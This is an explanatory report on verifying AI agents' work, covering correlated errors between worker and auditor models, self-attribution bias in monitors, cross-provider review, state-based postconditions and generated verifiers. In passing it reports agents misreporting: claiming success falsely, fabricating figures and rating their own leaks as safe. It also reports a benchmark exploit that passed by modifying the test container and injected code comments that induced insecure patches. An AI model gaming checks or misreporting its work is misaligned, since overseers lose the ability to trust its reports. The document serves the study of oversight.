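Factory, a company that sells coding agents, has built a similar system called Missions. Luan (2026) explains in *How Missions Work* that a coordinating agent writes a list of testable conditions before it plans any features, so that the plan can't influence the definition of success. After each group of features, some auditors review the code and the workers' logs, while others use the application without looking at the code. Some auditors therefore see the logs that Prabaker and Wilson chose to withhold. Factory lists Claude models for implementation and a different company's model, GPT-5.3, for validation.

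Luan reports figures for one run, which built a copy of the workplace chat program Slack in 16.5 hours. Validation took 37% of that time, compared with 11% for the evaluations of Anthropic's music program. The auditors raised 81 issues and classed 65 of them as blocking, and the coordinator added 21 repair tasks to the original 40 features. None of the six groups of features passed in the first round, but all had passed by the fourth.

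These figures show that the auditors changed the work a great deal, but the same auditors decided what was wrong and when it was fixed. Luan does not report any run without auditors or any independent test of the finished program. Factory's open questions include which validation strategy is best and how much validation is worthwhile.

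## Why an auditor can share the worker's errors

When Liang and colleagues used Sonnet both to test web applications and to grade them, the grader could repeat the tester's mistakes. The same can happen between a worker and its auditor. A second opinion is worth less when it errs in the same places as the first. The share of all work that is wrong and still passes is

$$P(\text{wrong and passes}) = P(\text{worker wrong}) \times P(\text{auditor misses} \mid \text{worker wrong}).$$

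Suppose 20% of a worker's output is wrong. If the auditor misses 30% of those errors, 6% of the output is wrong but still passes the audit. If it misses 80% of them, 16% does. A developer who measured the 30% miss rate on a different worker's mistakes would expect 6% and could get 16%.

A useful auditor has to be good at finding the errors that this worker makes, as well as making its own errors independently of the worker's. Auditor B in the earlier example flags 13% of claims at random, so its errors are unrelated to the worker's, but it still misses 87% of the failures.

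### Where shared errors come from

A worker and an auditor can share errors because they have the same training. If both run on the same model, both may treat a library function's results as sorted when they aren't.

The auditor and the worker can also share context or evidence. An auditor that reads the worker's explanation may adopt its reasoning, and one that sees only an outdated screenshot can't tell that the page has changed.

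The auditor and the worker can misread the task in the same way. Suppose a user asks for the removal of "old customers" from a mailing list, meaning people who closed their accounts. The worker removes everyone who hasn't bought anything for a year. An auditor that interprets the phrase the same way will approve the list, even if it checks every row.

Each remedy helps with some of these problems and leaves others alone:

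| Remedy | Same training | Same context or evidence | Same misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Helps in part | No help | Helps if it reads the request differently |
| Fresh context | No help | Removes the worker's reasoning but adds no evidence | Helps only if the conversation caused the misreading |
| New evidence, such as a state check | Can expose the error | Helps | No help if the check tests the wrong condition |
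| Specification from outside | Helps only where it states the disputed fact | No help | Helps |

### Rating one's own work in the same conversation

A model can become a worse auditor just because the work appears in the conversation as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for software issues from SWE-bench and rate how correct the patches were. The official tests determined which patches worked. The researchers asked for the rating in three ways:

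| Where the model rates its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, where the user presents the patch | 0.99 |
| In a later turn of the conversation that contains the patch | 0.92 |
| In the same reply that contains the patch | 0.89 |

When the patch appeared as the model's own, the model raised its ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. The same model did well in a new conversation, so this difficulty came from the context rather than its training.

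Telling models who wrote the code had much less effect. In new conversations, the researchers told models that an insecure patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings across these three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

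The bias also affected judgements of risk. In one test, fake maintainers' notes in code comments led models to write insecure patches. Models were up to five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

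A developer could easily overlook the problem. When the monitor rated patches from another source, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that had caused the drop. A test on a fixed set of other models' code would therefore overestimate how well the monitor judges its own code. Asking for the rating in the same conversation is also tempting because the model has already processed the text, so the rating takes less compute.

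The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor that produced the AUROC figures, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. The 0.99 is far better than code reviewers achieved in BOBA-Bench. One possible reason is that the patches here addressed different issues, so a monitor could do well partly by recognising the hard issues. BOBA-Bench's matched pairs ruled this out. Khullar and colleagues did not test long agent runs, where the bias may be larger or smaller.

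### Familiar text and familiar mistakes

A new conversation doesn't change the model's training. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that year that familiarity explains the preference, because models give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict. Khullar and colleagues, who summarise both papers, distinguish this self-preference from self-attribution bias. Self-preference concerns a choice between different outputs, and it can be harmless if the model's own answer is better. Self-attribution bias changes the rating of the same output.

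Using a different model as the auditor avoids self-preference, but different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%.

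An auditor that checks an answer by solving the question itself approves a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose the auditor errs on half of the questions that the worker gets wrong. If the two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the auditor misses 30% of the worker's errors, compared with 17% if both picked their wrong answers at random.

Choosing another company's model may not reduce this overlap much. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, when two models were both wrong, they agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm if they came from the same developer, and about 7 points more often on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so choosing two strong models also increases the overlap in their remaining errors.

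Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers therefore compared the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

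$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

Nine AI judges, working without an answer key, marked answers from 39 models. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate models from different developers made more similar mistakes.

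These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. Both papers also rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier. An agent that can run code or open a page may find an error that it would have repeated if it had relied on memory.

### Adding a reviewer from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared self-review with review by other companies' models on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers listed the errors they found, and a program matched these to the planted ones.

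| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the original conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, new conversation | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

Only the repeated review in the original conversation differed significantly in F1 from the review by Opus in a new conversation. With only 30 pieces of work, the experiment doesn't establish whether a fresh context or another company's model makes a single review better. The precision figures may be too low, because reviewers got no credit for finding real errors that hadn't been planted.

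The reviewers' overlap is more informative. These are the planted errors found by one set of Opus reviews in new conversations and one set of GPT-5.4 reviews:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus found it | 35 | 21 |
| Opus missed it | 29 | 65 |

GPT-5.4 missed 38% of the errors that Opus found and 69% of those that Opus missed. If the two models' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. Some of this dependence probably arose because certain errors were hard for any reviewer to find.

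Even so, the mixed pair found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Opus reviews found 42.7%. This clear gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Opus. On the 29 pieces of work with complete results, the mixed pair found 56.6% and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The best choice may also depend on the material. On code, Opus in a new conversation had an F1 of 40.7%, ahead of every reviewer from another company. On tutorials, all the other companies' models did better than Opus. Different training also produced a new type of false alarm. Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge, and most of these were reports that a real feature or tool did not exist. Song used keywords to classify the false alarms, and nobody checked the results by hand.

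These results call for caution because Song is the only author and the records of the Opus reviews can't be compared with the model's raw output. The work was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the matching program may have missed some correct findings. Another limitation is that the errors were planted on purpose, while a worker's own mistakes may come from beliefs that the auditor shares.

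*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes a way to correct for matching errors. It mixes sham defects, which aren't in the document, with the real ones and measures how often the judges wrongly credit a reviewer with finding them. If $p$ is the observed recall, $s$ the share of known matches that the judges recognise and $f$ the share of sham defects that they credit, the corrected recall is

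$$\frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

With $p$ at 40%, $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 10%, the corrected recall is 37.5%. The correction assumes that the judges make errors at the same rate on the reviewers' actual findings.

*Gym-Anything* (2026), which builds practice environments for agents, reports an example with errors that nobody planted. For one application, an auditor using the builder's model and an auditor using a different model both found the main fault, which was that three of five tasks relied on data that nobody had loaded. The auditor using the different model also found a wrong file path, incompatible software versions and a download from an unofficial source. A second audit with the builder's model might have found some of these too, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of changing models.

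People and models also tend to miss the same bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on bugs that human reviewers had caught before a change entered the main code and bugs that people found only later. The model's top five findings covered 79.6% of the bugs caught early and 64.2% of those found later. The benchmark contains equal numbers of both, so humans and the model together would catch about 82% of its bugs, compared with 86% if their misses were independent. The model is still a useful second reviewer here, although these figures don't include its false alarms or any bug that everyone missed.

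Another company's model still has to be good at reviewing, which none of the ten models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* was.

### Who audits the auditor

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring agents have the same limits as the agents they supervise. If a worker needs an auditor because it is unreliable, the auditor seems to need one too, and so on. In the paper's experiments with 15 models, agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. An auditor built on such a model may be just as inconsistent.

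The reply is that an auditor doesn't have to be perfect if it fails independently of the worker. Suppose again that 20% of the work is wrong and that each auditor misses 30% of the errors. The table compares independent auditors with auditors that all miss the same fifth of the worker's errors. Each figure is the share of all work that is wrong and passes every auditor.

| Number of auditors | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
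|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |

If auditors share a blind spot, even an unlimited number of them would let through 4% of the work. Adding auditors also increases false alarms. If each one independently rejects 10% of correct work, three together reject 27%.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore call for monitors whose failures are independent of the agent's. A fixed rule, such as a program that blocks refunds above a certain amount, doesn't have a language model's blind spots. But it covers only the cases its designer anticipated, so it can't replace an auditor that looks for unexpected mistakes.

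Independence also depends on the review taking place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) requires evidence that the reviewer received all the material, returned a usable verdict and ran on a separate provider's resources. In a test with simulated faults, a cancelled review could still count as completed. Song found a similar error in the records of the comparison above, which initially counted 14 failed model calls as reviews with no findings.

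## Checking the effect instead of the report

A state check, such as the hidden success condition in the browser experiment, shares no training with the worker, and a confident message doesn't change its result. It can still go wrong, because someone has to decide what it checks for.

### A refund of $245

Suppose a customer has returned a chair from order 1182, and the worker has to refund its price of $245. A careful state check takes six steps.

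1. A developer writes the postcondition before the run, so that the worker's result can't influence it.
2. The developer keeps the postcondition and the checking program out of the worker's reach. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, cite an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks for coding and command-line work without solving a single task. It worked because the official tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.
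3. The program records the refunds, orders and accounts before the worker starts.
4. It records them again after the worker has stopped. An earlier check could miss a last action that undoes the work.
5. It compares the two records and tests that the required change occurred and that nothing else changed.
6. It stores the worker's claim next to the result. The claim has no effect on the verdict, but it shows whether a failed run was an honest failure or a false success.

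Let $R_0$ be the set of refund records before the run and $R_1$ the set after it. The check requires exactly one new record $x$, with the right order number and amount:

$$R_1 \setminus R_0 = \{x\}, \qquad \text{order}(x) = 1182, \qquad \text{amount}(x) = 245.00.$$

No other record may change, except in ways that are part of a refund, such as a new order status. The table compares this full check with two simpler ones.

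| Result of the run | Order has a refund | Order has a refund of $245 | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| $24.50 refunded | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| $245 refunded on the wrong order | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| $245 refunded twice | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $245 refunded, and another customer's account credited | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $245 refunded once, nothing else changed | Pass | Pass | Pass |

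The simpler checks also ignore the state before the run. If the company had refunded another $245 chair from the same order last month, both checks would pass even if the worker did nothing.

Testing that nothing else changed is hard in a live system, because customers and employees keep changing records while the worker runs. The developer can run the task on a copy of the database or check only the changes made through the worker's account. The developer also has to list every permitted change. If a refund also returns the chair to the stock count and the list omits this, the check will reject every correct refund.

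### Errors that hide a success

An error message doesn't prove that an action failed. If the server issues the refund but its reply gets lost, the worker sees a timeout and tries again, and the customer receives a second refund, for a total of $490.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, from August 2026, describes four faults that separate a tool's reply from its effect:

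- The server carries out the action, but the reply arrives too late or never.
- The action succeeds, but the database still returns the old data for a while.
- Only part of the action takes effect, sometimes with a reply that signals success.
- Another person or program changes the record after the worker has read it, so an action based on the old data fails.

The researchers' remedy is to check before retrying. After an unclear reply, the software around the tool waits and then checks the postcondition, which is the state the action should have produced. If the postcondition holds, the software reports success, and if it doesn't, the software repeats the action. If the check returns "unknown", the software waits and checks again. Without the "unknown" result, a slow database would make a successful refund look like a failure, and the software would issue a second one.

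Each request also carries an idempotency key, a code that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The researchers compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. A retry has to reuse the original key, because a key computed in the next time window would make the retry look like a new request. The content must also identify the item. Otherwise, two genuine refunds of $245 could get the same key, and the server would ignore the second.

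The experiment used a simulated environment and a small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row and record the invoice. The researchers injected faults at three levels, with timeout probabilities of 5%, 20% and 35%, and ran each combination 25 times.

| Task and fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, verify first | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, verify first |
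|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Duplicates fell in every setting. The researchers call all six reductions significant in their summary, but their p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels are 0.050 and 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gain in success was significant only for the customer task at the high fault level.

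The comparison also favours the method, because the plain-retry prompt told the agent not to check the state before trying again. Without that instruction, the agent might sometimes have checked.

In a separate experiment on the customer task, the researchers tested which part of the method helped. Plain retry succeeded in about 58% of runs, verification without retry in 80%, and verification followed by a retry in 72%. The difference between the last two may be chance, but nothing suggests that the retry helped. The success and duplicate rates add up to 100% for each version, so each duplicate apparently counted as a failure. In the main experiment, many runs with duplicates counted as successes. A check of the final invoice would pass even if the agent had written the same row twice, which is why the refund check counts new records.

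### Checks that models write

Writing a postcondition for one kind of refund is quick, but a team whose agents do thousands of different tasks can't write every check by hand. People also write faulty checks. Zhang and colleagues recount how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were chosen from those that passed this review, but a later audit found that the tests for 26 of them accepted wrong patches.

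*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write the checks instead. The model receives the same instruction and environment that a worker would, and writes a program, called a verifier, that must accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. It may test the verifier on solutions it writes itself, but it has no access to the official check or the hidden cases used for scoring.

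The benchmark has 222 tasks with 4,993 hidden cases. Of these, 1,566 are correct solutions, including many that reach the goal by a different route from the official one. The other 3,427 are wrong and include unfinished work, near misses and 798 attacks, such as faked signs of success. The researchers dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because of faults in the official checks. Of the dropped tasks, 37 came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 35 of those 37, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

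The table shows six of the 19 models. For Youden's J, a rejected wrong solution counts as a caught failure, and a correct solution that the program didn't accept counts as a false alarm.

| Model that wrote the check | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Attacks accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 0.54 |
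| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% | 0.14 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 0.11 |

Across all 19 models, the generated checks failed to accept 30% to 79% of correct solutions and failed to reject 4% to 21% of wrong ones. Some of these failures were crashes or missing answers, but every model's checks explicitly rejected most of the correct solutions they didn't accept. The best J is far above the 0.15 of the best reviewer in BOBA-Bench, but the comparison is loose because many of the wrong solutions here were deliberately incomplete or broken, while BOBA-Bench's reviewers faced real mistakes by strong models.

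The models did best on tasks where the check only has to compare function calls, accepting 79.2% of correct solutions on average. On tasks that change the state of an environment, such as issuing a refund, the average was 27.7%.

In records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checking programs that failed every solution to their task, right or wrong. Such a program blocks all attacks, so a low rate of accepted attacks is weak evidence that it works well. A developer could detect the problem by running one known-correct solution through the program and seeing it rejected.

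GPT-6 Astra wrote one of these programs for a banking task, in which the agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer was closing an account. The program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that reads the customer's dispute history, so it treated the query as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine correct solutions. In a shop task, another program had to recognise three office items by keyword. Its keyword list didn't include headphones, so it found only two of the items and rejected every correct solution.

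The models' own tests didn't catch these faults. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs. In eight, the model had tested only solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. In the other eight, the model submitted the program before any correct solution had passed a complete test. More reasoning hardly helped GPT-6 Astra, whose overall J changed by about 0.01 or less between low and high effort. At high effort, it often used up its 20 permitted test runs while exploring and had none left to test the finished program.

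### Better instructions for writing checks

*Veritas* tries to prevent such faults with better instructions. It gives a coding agent a list of the evidence that the finished check will receive, a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, and nine principles for writing checks. Under these principles, the check must follow the state if the transcript and the state disagree, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without cancelling it. The check's conditions should also be as loose as possible while still separating correct from wrong solutions.

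As in *VerifierBench*, the agent sees the task and the starting environment but no solution. Zhang and colleagues scored the checks by κ, which measures agreement with the official verdicts beyond chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. With GLM-5.2 as the model throughout, *Veritas* reached 0.79 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary agent harnesses, and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 0.39.

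The principles mattered most on τ²-bench, where removing them lowered κ from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the same harness with no additions. The agent still had the rule library, but it wrote more conditions and rejected more correct work. Even with the principles, *Veritas* accepted only 45% of the official reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

These results come from one run per configuration, and the researchers constructed most of the solutions. *Veritas*'s advantage also depended on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex harness wrote better checks than *Veritas* on all three state-based and code benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

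### Using the same check again

A generated check becomes cheap if many runs can reuse it. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a program took a median of 0.6 seconds to check a result in an online work service, compared with 21 seconds for a model that inspected the service itself. Writing a program paid for itself in model fees after a median of 10 to 12 checks.

A program that a model writes to check a task may store an answer from the run it was written for. In one task, the worker had to assign a garden plot to a person without changing the plot's status. The status was "Active" when DeepSeek Pro wrote the check, and one version of the program stored that word. In a new run that started with the status "Dormant", this version rejected the correct result and accepted one in which the plot had wrongly become active. A second version compared the status before and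 after the run and judged all the tested results correctly.

Ning and colleagues changed the starting data in this way for 48 tasks. On the new data, programs written by two DeepSeek models accepted about 89% of correct results and 2% to 4% of wrong ones. These programs did much better than the state checks in *VerifierBench*, possibly because the prompt explicitly told the models to derive the requirements from the starting state.

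To test directly whether checking helps, the researchers also put some of the programs into a loop. Two workers, DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek Pro, each finished 22 tasks. The loop delivered a result if the program accepted it. Otherwise, it sent the worker a rejection without a reason and allowed up to two more attempts. For comparison, another version of the loop only prompted the worker to finish the request and preserve completed work. The table shows how many correct results each version delivered.

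| Treatment of finished work | DeepSeek Flash | DeepSeek Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver without a check | 20 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Ask the worker to finish, without a verdict | 20 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Deliver only if the generated check passes | 17 of 22 | 16 of 22 |

The check made the outcome worse. The workers alone got 42 of 44 tasks right, leaving only two failures to repair, and the loop delivered nine fewer correct results than they did.

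The check had more to repair when the work started out only partly done, but it again led to 17 and 16 correct deliveries, compared with 20 and 22 for the neutral request. Across both experiments, the loop withheld 17 results, 13 of which met the requirements.

Some false rejections also made the work worse. In one case, the worker had assigned issues to the current Backend team, as the user wanted. The program rejected this, so the worker moved two issues to an older team. The program accepted that change, and the error ended up in the delivered work. Telling the worker what the supposed fault was might have helped it recognise the false alarm, or might have led it to make the same wrong change faster.

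Testing the programs on labelled results from the new data would have identified most of the harmful ones. Ning and colleagues counted each pairing of a program with a worker's run. In 33 pairings, the program had judged every test result correctly, and 32 of those pairings led to correct deliveries from both the finished and the partly finished work. In another 11, the program had made an error, and only one of those pairings led to correct deliveries from both.

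When a model inspects the service in place of the program, it rejects fewer correct results but accepts more wrong ones. On tasks that concern a whole collection of items, DeepSeek Flash accepted 98.6% of correct results and 31.7% of wrong ones when it judged them directly. Its programs accepted 77.8% of correct results and 3.5% of wrong ones.

### When the evidence is a screenshot

A developer can't read the database of a public website, so the best available evidence of what an agent did there is often the screenshots from its run. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an auditor for this situation, the Universal Verifier, in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*.

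The auditor first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. In early versions, one model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, and the criteria drifted toward what the agent had done. For each criterion, the auditor then selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. It scores the run once from the agent's text and actions and again with the screenshots added, since a difference can expose an unsupported claim. A separate step looks for unrequested side effects. In one run, the user asked only for a comparison of shipping costs, but the agent also put the product in the shopping cart.

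The auditor scores process and outcome separately. The process score is the share of points the agent earned for carrying out the steps well, and the outcome score is a yes or no for whether the user got what they wanted. If a login wall blocks a purchase and the agent reports this, it can earn full marks for process even though the outcome is a failure. In a loop where the agent retries after criticism, separate scores could prevent useless retries, because criticising the agent won't remove the login wall.

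When the agent's claims and the screenshots disagree, the screenshots decide. The auditor also distinguishes between kinds of unsupported claims:

| Relation of claim to evidence | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The page shows a booking calendar, but the agent says there is no booking system | Failure |
| Fabrication | The agent states a price that appears in no screenshot | Failure |
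| Omission | The agent names the best hockey team in a conference after viewing one of its two divisions | Failure |
| Supported inference | No page shows a way to book, and the agent reports that online booking is unavailable | Success |

Some contradictions are easy to overlook. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, although the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

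Rosset and colleagues compared their auditor with two older ones on 140 runs that their own experts had labelled. The runs came from Fara-7B, a small model for computer use. All three auditors used GPT-5.2 in this comparison.

| Auditor | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |
| WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |

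The Universal Verifier rarely missed a failure, but it rejected nearly a third of the successes. Earlier versions were even stricter because they added requirements that weren't in the task. For a task that asked for a concert and songs by its performers, an early list of criteria also included ticket information and web links. The run failed with 5 of 9 points, but it passed with 5 of 6 when the extra criteria were removed.

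Outside annotators labelled 106 runs before and after seeing the auditor's verdict. On the labels they gave before seeing it, the auditor's κ for outcomes was 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had judged successful. On the labels they gave afterwards, its κ was 0.58. The researchers also claim, based on the 0.58, that their auditor agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, because the annotators' κ with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57.

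The earlier labels weren't necessarily more accurate. After reading the auditor's reasons, annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had accepted an agent's answer to a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche because the agent had set the right filters, but then noticed a cheaper car in the same results. The annotators may have corrected real mistakes, or the auditor's explanations may have persuaded them, and we can't distinguish the two from this experiment.

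### A correct result by a broken procedure

Suppose the worker refunds $245 on the right order but never verifies the customer's identity. The refund check passes, even though the worker would also have paid an impostor. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao et al., 2026) calls it corrupt success when an agent reaches the correct end state but breaks a mandatory rule. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Cao and colleagues found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported by τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. These runs don't count as false successes because their end states were correct.

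Such violations vary in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs (83%) with a perfect τ²-bench score. One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference to the result. A high share of runs with violations therefore doesn't mean that a similar share did something harmful.

Some procedural rules can become postconditions. If the company's software logs each identity check, the refund check can require a log entry for the right customer that predates the refund. In a τ²-bench task that Zhang and colleagues describe, one generated check accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth. The check by *Veritas* queried the database, found no record of an identity check, and rejected the run.

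The database doesn't show whether an agent followed other rules, such as a duty to explain a fee before charging it. A transcript judge can check some of these, and the better judge in Mohammadi's experiment did well at finding skipped steps. A state check and a transcript judge can therefore complement each other, as long as a good score from the judge can't override a failed state check.

### Effects beyond one run

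A refund record shows that the company has issued the refund, but the money may take days to arrive, and the bank may return it if the customer has closed the account. A second check a week later can catch this, but too late for the worker to correct its message in the same run. Waiting doesn't help with goals that are purely a matter of taste. Macedo excludes them from loops because no reproducible check can determine when a worker has written a prize-winning novel.

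A job can be incomplete even when every agent finishes its own task and reports it accurately. *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, an account from ordinary use, describes eight agents that converted eight repositories to the same file format. Each agent finished its repository and reported this correctly. But none of them updated the shared document that tracked the project's progress, because another agent might be editing it, so the document was out of date when all eight had finished. A postcondition for each repository would have passed all eight times, so the project also needed one for the shared document.

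The same author took more care with a riskier job, in which an agent reported deleting 474 files of personal notes. The author counted the deletions in the version history, opened four of the files the agent said it had kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. The agent's report was accurate. But a sample of eight rows has about a 66% chance of missing an error that affects 5% of the rows.

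## How an auditing loop produces busywork

A team can use state checks to count how many of its agents' tasks failed. Without these checks, it may judge an auditing loop by how many findings the auditor files and how many the worker closes. Both counts can grow every month while the number of failures reaching users stays the same.

### From comment to closed finding

Developers on GitHub propose changes to a project in pull requests, and an AI reviewer can comment on the changed lines. One AI reviewer warned about a possible problem with an input, and the developer replied that the code four lines above already handled it. This exchange is one of 470 that *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) sorted by the developer's response. The mistaken comment did little harm because a person read it and left the code alone.

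In an auditing loop, the same comment would go to an agent, and the result could look like this:

1. A developer instructs the auditor to look for problems, and it reports one.
2. The worker adds a second check for the same input.
3. The worker replies that it has fixed the problem, and the system closes the finding.
4. The dashboard shows one more finding and one more fix.

The program now has more code and as many failures as before.

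Experiments support the first two steps. When Sun, Yan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna coding sessions that contained nothing worth reporting, it still raised an alarm in at least 84% of them. Workers also rarely reject a finding. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, GPT-5.6 almost always responded to simulated false alarms by changing code that was already correct. An accident in the experiment suggests that it did so because it didn't know the alarms were false. In a first run, the researchers had left files containing the schedule of false alarms in a folder that the worker could open. GPT-5.6 read at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts, and it resubmitted its code unchanged after 11.3% of the false alarms. That share was 1.2% in the first-run attempts where it had not opened the files, and 1.4% after the researchers hid them.

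GPT-5.6 could therefore leave correct code alone when it had seen that the alarm was false, but it almost never worked this out from the code itself. The wording of the alarm may have contributed, since it included an instruction to fix the code and resubmit but no way to dispute the finding.

Real findings can also produce a lot of fruitless work. When the researchers repeated the bare failure message for up to eight rounds, GPT-5.6 used a median of 16.5 model calls per mistake it repaired and 78 per mistake it never repaired.

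### What the two auditors' findings achieve

Auditors A and B from the earlier example each review 1,000 completion claims, 50 of which are false, and file 130 findings. On average, 35 of A's findings are real, compared with 6 or 7 of B's. Each auditor's effect on the number of failures depends on how many real mistakes the worker repairs and how much correct work it breaks after false alarms.

BOBA-Bench provides both rates for four workers. Two repaired the code in the conversation where they had written it, and two started a new conversation. The table applies these rates to the two auditors as an illustration. The workers were working on Python projects and were told only that their work had failed, so the rates may not hold for other tasks.

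| Worker | Real mistakes repaired | Correct work broken after a false alarm | Auditor A: repaired / broken | Auditor B: repaired / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30.0% | 1.4% | 11 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, same conversation | 45.4% | 1.7% | 16 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 16.8% | 5.4% | 6 / 5 | 1 / 7 |
| GPT-6.1, new conversation | 12.6% | 4.4% | 4 / 4 | 1 / 5 |

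In the same conversation, Auditor A reduces the 50 failures to between 36 and 41, and Auditor B leaves about 50. If the worker closes every finding after making an edit, the dashboard shows 130 findings and 130 closures for each auditor.

In a new conversation, even Auditor A hardly helps, and Auditor B raises the number of failures to about 55. Without the earlier conversation, the worker fixes fewer mistakes and damages more correct work.

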